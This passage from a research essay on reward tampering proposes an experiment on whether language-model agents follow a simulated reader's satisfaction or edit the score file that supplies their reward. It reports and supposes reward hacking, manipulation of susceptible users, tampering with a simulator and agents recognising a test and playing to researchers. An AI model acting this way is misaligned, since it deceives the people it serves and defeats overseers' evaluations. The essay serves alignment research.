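where Rⱼ(k) is person j's reward at step k. The first sum runs over all the people the model knows and the second over all steps from t onwards. E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

To estimate someone's reward, the model would swap the names in a conversation and consider its own message from the recipient's side. Maria's assistant would imagine receiving the report it had just written. Hewson assumes that other people's rewards resemble the model's own, which is risky here. An assistant that valued high numbers in a file would conclude that Maria valued them too, and could fill her file with 10s while trying to help her.

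One part of Hewson's design would help when rewards are based on the system's thoughts. A prediction module learns only from its errors, while a separate behaviour module also learns from rewards. The module that predicts how Maria will react therefore isn't directly rewarded for predicting that she will be pleased, though the two modules share some machinery. Hewson reports no experiments, and acknowledges that current model architectures can't run the scheme and that the scheme lacks a worked-out way to infer what other people find rewarding.

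### What language models already know about people

A language model trains on a vast amount of text about what people want and feel before it receives its first reward, so it may already have the concepts that the gosling's brain has to acquire from a crude signal.

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple detectors that could read a user's apparent age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model. When they changed this activity, the model's answers changed to suit a different kind of user. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Luo Lab at Stanford University comments that, given such experiments, a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention may be useful in language models.

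This is encouraging for Byrnes's plan to search a network for emotion concepts and label them. But finding a concept of satisfaction is not enough to identify Maria's satisfaction. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, and that they may develop something like human psychology to do so. An active satisfaction pattern could therefore represent the satisfaction of the character the model is playing, of somebody in a document, or of Maria.

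Designers could use stories to test whether a detector follows a person's feeling or the score they type. In one story, a reader loves a report but types 3 by accident. In another, a bored reader types 9. Each story states both the feeling and the score, so it supplies labels that real data lack. A detector that gave a high reading for the first reader and a low one for the second would be following the feeling. Other stories could vary who has the feeling. This method is a suggestion, and a detector that worked on stories would still need testing on real conversations.

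Already having the concept makes the person hypothesis easier to learn. But the same text teaches a model about files, tests and graders, which makes the record hypotheses easier to learn too. Højmark and colleagues found that a model with plenty of knowledge about people increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Knowledge of people also makes them easier to exploit. The models that learned to manipulate only the susceptible 2% of simulated users had to recognise those users first.

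Later training affects how the model uses these concepts, and that effect may depend on what the model expects a score to mean before the rewards begin. Designers could use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to teach a model that scores are evidence of how people feel. Doing so may be the most practical way to give a current language model something like a person-favouring prior.

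### An experiment that would test the prior

One suggestion for a direct test is to train agents on scores that match a simulated person's feelings, then change the setup so that the scores and feelings no longer match.

The simulated Maria is a program with a hidden satisfaction level from 0 to 10, which depends on whether a report is accurate, short and on time. After each report, she replies, decides whether to forward the report, and types her satisfaction level into a file. The agent sees these actions and receives the number in the file as its reward. During training, the number always equals her satisfaction level.

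Before this training, researchers would divide copies of one language model into four groups and give each group a different set of invented documents.

| Group | What its documents describe |
|---|---|
| Person | Scores report how satisfied a reader is. |
| Record | Scores are entries in a file that a reward program reads. |
| Sales | Scores report how much a company sells after a report. |
| Neutral | Office life, with no mention of scores. |

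As in Højmark and colleagues' study, none of the documents would describe how AI systems behave. The sales group matters because sales are also far from the agent's input but aren't anybody's experience. If this group treated Maria as well as the person group did, the benefit wouldn't come from a bias towards people in particular. The researchers could vary the strength of the prior by giving some copies 100 documents and others 1,000 or 10,000.

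In the test, the file is stuck at 5 and Maria's satisfaction is also 5. The agent has time for only one action. It can correct a mistake in the report, which raises her satisfaction to 8 and leaves the file at 5, or it can change the file to 8 and leave the mistake. The agent receives no rewards at this stage, so it can't learn from the test. The result for each group is

person gap = rate of correcting the report − rate of changing the file

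which is 1 if the agents always follow Maria and −1 if they always follow the file. An agent might correct the report only because it doesn't realise what changing the file would do. The researchers should therefore also ask each agent to predict Maria's satisfaction, the file and the reward after each action, and check whether the agents that predict all three correctly still correct the report.

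Next, the researchers would turn the rewards back on and count how many rounds pass before each agent starts changing the file. For an ideal Bayesian learner, this delay would grow with the logarithm of the prior odds, as in the earlier example of Maria's slips. A neural network won't follow this rule exactly, and its learning rate also affects how soon it switches. But if every group has the same learning rate, the researchers could use the delays to roughly compare the strength of each group's bias.

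Half of each group should maximise the reward. The other half should maximise their estimate of Maria's satisfaction and use the reward only as evidence about it. If the earlier argument about objectives is right, agents in the first half will eventually change the file whichever documents they have read, while those in the second half will keep correcting the report as long as their estimates remain accurate. A spelling program could score some additional copies, to test whether the person documents lead agents to imagine a satisfied reader when there isn't one.

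The simulated Maria's satisfaction is itself a number in a computer's memory, so a capable agent might regard it as one more record and could set it to 10 if it gained access to the simulator. The agent might also recognise the test and do whatever it thought the researchers wanted. A later version could use real readers and interview them about each report without showing the interviews to the agent. This would be slower and more expensive, and people don't always report their feelings accurately.
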